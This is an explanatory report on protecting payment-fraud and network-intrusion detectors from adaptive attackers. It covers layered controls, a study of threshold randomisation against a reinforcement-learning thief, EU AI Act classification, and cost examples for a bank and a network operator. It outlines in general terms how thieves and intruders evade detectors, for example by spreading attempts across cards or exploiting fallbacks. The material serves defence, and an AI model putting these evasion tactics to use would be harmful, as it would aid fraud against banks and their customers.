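| Limited feedback | Knowledge of which attempts worked | Refusals without a reason | The result is visible anyway, for example when goods arrive |
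| Rate limits | Large numbers of quick probes | Delays for busy customers | The attacker spreads attempts over many cards or machines |
| Extra authentication | The use of card details alone | An extra step, which some people fail | A scammer persuades the customer to approve |
| Delayed payment | Quick answers and quick access to money | Urgent payments arrive late | The fraud goes unnoticed until the delay ends |
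| Random audits | Certainty that a low score avoids inspection | Questions about innocent payments | Staff can check only a few events |
| Human review | The benefit of changes that fool only software | Waiting and less privacy | A good cover story, or too many alerts |
| Frequent model changes | The lasting value of what they have learned | Less consistent decisions | Old and new models share a weakness |
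| A fallback for when the model fails | The benefit of disabling the model | Stricter limits during an outage | The fallback is easier to beat than the model |

Extra checks help most when they fail on different events. A model and a set of rules that each miss 20% of attacks will together miss 4% if their failures are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same attacks. A rule that uses the amount, the hour and the type of shop may therefore add little to a model that relies on the same three features.

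The usefulness of extra authentication depends heavily on which payments trigger it. If customers had to confirm only the payments that the model flags as suspicious, a payment disguised to evade the model would skip the check. The bank also has to choose some payments by other means, such as a fixed rule or a random draw.

In the earlier example, a thief with 50 stolen cards and an 80% chance of getting each payment past the model made 200 successful payments on average. Suppose the bank also asks for confirmation of a random fifth of payments, the thief passes 10% of those checks, and a failed check blocks the card. Each payment's chance of success falls to 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or 65.6%, and the expected number of successful payments falls to about 95. Checking every payment would reduce that number to about four. If the bank handles ten million payments a month, checking a fifth of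 them means two million requests, so it would probably concentrate the checks on large payments and unfamiliar devices.

Authentication does much less against scams in which the customer makes the payment, because the real customer can pass the check. A delay is more useful there, since it gives the customer time to have doubts or talk to somebody. It also slows a thief who is learning from each result. But most payments the bank holds will be legitimate, and a delay of several hours is impractical at a shop counter.

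Hiding feedback can conflict with stopping attacks. An intrusion detector that only raises alerts gives an attack like NetMasquerade no feedback to train on, but it also lets malicious traffic through until staff respond. A company could immediately block the most dangerous traffic and only raise alerts about the rest, so that an intruder learns little from less dangerous probes.

Rate limits have a similar weakness if they count the wrong thing. A limit of five payments an hour per card hardly affects a thief who uses each card twice. Limits per device, delivery address or receiving account make it harder to avoid detection by spreading attempts across cards, though they also catch families who share a computer.

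Random audits catch individual attacks, and Raff and colleagues point out that they also put an upper bound on how common attacks are, which provides a value of p for the cost model. If staff check 3,000 random payments and find no disguised fraud, they can be 95% confident that it makes up less than 0.1% of payments. At five minutes each, the checks take 250 hours. The estimate depends on staff being able to recognise disguised fraud when they check a payment, which may require asking the cardholder.

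Human reviewers can use information that the model doesn't have, such as what a customer says on the phone. To catch disguised attacks, they have to spend part of their time on low-scoring events, which means leaving some ordinary alerts for later.

A company also has to decide what happens if the detector breaks down. If a bank accepts every payment during an outage, thieves have a reason to cause one, but refusing every payment leaves customers unable to buy food. A reasonable compromise is to accept small purchases at familiar shops and ask for confirmation of the rest. A hospital could keep its existing network connections open and allow new ones only to approved addresses.

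### Changing the model before a thief learns it

An attacker's knowledge of a model becomes less useful when the model changes. Mead, Lewris and colleagues tested this in *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments* by simulating a thief who uses reinforcement learning, like the attacker in FRAUD-RLA.

The thief uses 200 stolen cards, one after another. Each card costs $50, and each time the thief chooses between a small payment worth $5 and a large one worth $50. A card stops working when the detector blocks a payment or after five successful payments.

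Mead and colleagues trained the detector on a sample from nearly 86 million card transactions supplied by a major financial institution. It is a logistic regression with three features: the number of small payments already made on the card, the number of large ones, and the size of the current payment. This makes it a weak detector. It scores a random fraud above a random genuine payment about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

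Over ten trials, the thief quickly learned the most profitable sequence of payments when the detector's threshold stayed the same. When the threshold changed at random every 64 cards, the thief captured a smaller share of the money available. The share fell further with changes every 32 cards and every 16, but changing the threshold more often than that brought no clear benefit.

This is good evidence that changes disrupt learning, but weaker evidence that they reduce losses. The result measures the thief's gain on a scale where 0% is a loss of $50 and 100% is the most the thief could make at the current threshold. If that maximum is $100 on a card, a thief who scores 90% makes $85. If a higher threshold raises the maximum to $200, a thief who scores only 60% makes $100, so the bank loses more even though the thief's score has fallen.

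Randomly changing the threshold also affects honest customers, because lowering it produces more false alarms. Mead and colleagues changed only the threshold, so the detector always ranked payments in the same order. A thief who finds a kind of payment with a very low score can keep using it at any threshold in the normal range. Mead and colleagues suggest switching between different kinds of model, which might help more, but they did not test this.

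The speed of the change matters too. Raff and colleagues describe retraining every three months as a slow way to make attacks stop working. A thief with 50 cards could use them all in a day. Quarterly retraining wouldn't stop that thief, but it could keep other criminals from still using the same method years later.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some AI systems to be protected against adversarial examples, but this requirement probably won't apply to most payment-fraud and intrusion detectors. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, covers only "high-risk" systems, which must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning and to inputs designed to cause mistakes.

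Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or prescribe adversarial training. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, so measures outside the model can count. Systems that keep learning after deployment must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these rules.

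The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. A model that only looks for stolen cards doesn't assess creditworthiness, so the exception matters more for systems that look for forged documents or suspicious patterns in loan applications.

The European Commission explains how it interprets the list in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, but its final position could differ. The part on this list, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), states that the exception applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose. A bank may then also use the system's output in a credit decision. The exception doesn't cover anti-money-laundering systems, but these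 are high-risk under this heading only if they also assess creditworthiness.

The rules do cover some fraud detection. According to the same draft, a system that looks for fraud in applications for essential public benefits is high-risk because its alerts can delay or prevent access to those benefits, even if a person investigates every application it flags.

The draft's example for networks is a system that monitors traffic on an electricity company's network and warns staff about intruders. This system isn't high-risk if its only purpose is cybersecurity. A system is high-risk if it looks for anomalies in the operation of the grid to support decisions such as shutting it down. The law firm Cuatrecasas also reads the draft as excluding systems intended only for cybersecurity from the critical-infrastructure category.

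Even high-risk systems don't have to meet Article 15 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already in use by the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also confirms that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the conditions of the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products.

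However the AI Act classifies their detectors, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks since January 2025 to manage and test the risks in their computer systems. NIST's 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning lists attacks a bank can consider in these tests, but it is voluntary and sets no pass mark. So for most detectors of the kinds described here, the company has to decide how much robustness is enough.

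### A card issuer

A hypothetical card-issuing bank sees 10,000 frauds a month, with an average loss of €100. Its ordinary model catches 58% of ordinary frauds and 20% of disguised ones. A robust model with the same false-positive rate catches 54% and 45%. The rates for ordinary fraud roughly match the results of Melo and colleagues, and the rates for disguised fraud are assumptions.

| Share of fraud that is disguised | Ordinary model catches | Robust model catches | Monthly effect of switching |
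|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,610 | 5,355 | €25,500 more lost |
| 14% | 5,268 | 5,274 | About even |
| 30% | 4,660 | 5,130 | €47,000 saved |

To find out which row it is in, the bank can run the robust model alongside the ordinary one for a few months without acting on the robust model's scores. When cardholders report frauds, the bank counts how many each model would have caught. It doesn't need to know why each thief chose a particular payment. This test somewhat favours the robust model, because thieves are adapting only to the ordinary model, which makes the decisions.

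Before switching models, the bank should add limits per device and delivery address, and ask for confirmation of some payments that the model classifies as safe. If these measures stop 90% of both kinds of fraud that get past the model, the robust model still breaks even at 14%. But the saving in the last row falls from €47,000 to €4,700 a month, which may not cover the cost of building and maintaining the robust model. If losses remain high despite these measures, or if the bank learns that somebody has stolen its model, robust training becomes a much better investment.

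The bank should also keep its fraud model separate from the one that sets credit limits, because a model used equally for both could lose the AI Act's exception for fraud detection and be classed as high-risk.

### A network operator

False alarms are a bigger obstacle for a company that monitors its own network. Suppose it sees a million flows a day and its detector has a false-positive rate of 0.01%, or about 100 false alarms a day. If a robust model raised the rate to 0.05%, staff would have 400 more false alarms to check each day. At five minutes each, those would take 33 hours, or about four people working full-time.

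The company could get more protection from a rule that adds up the data sent across flows instead of judging each flow separately. If each computer can send only 500 MB a day to unfamiliar outside addresses, an intruder copying 10 GB from one computer needs at least 20 days, even if every flow looks harmless. The intruder could use several computers or a cloud service that the company already trusts, so the company would also need limits for those routes. Staff who upload large files would need an exemption, and an intruder might look for a computer that has one.

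Software on the computers provides a second, more independent source of evidence, because it can record which program opened a connection, and disguising the packets doesn't change that record. An intruder with full control of a computer might falsify the record, so the company should send copies to a separate machine as soon as the events happen.

If the detector is a commercial product, the company should assume that an intruder can practise on a copy. It can ask the supplier how the detector performed in tests where the attacker had a copy, and it can adjust the product to its own traffic so that an attack that works on the copy is less likely to work on the company's version. An internet provider has fewer alternatives because it can't install software on its customers' computers or set limits that suit each customer, so it has more reason to use a robust model, as long as the model doesn't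 raise more alarms than its staff can check.
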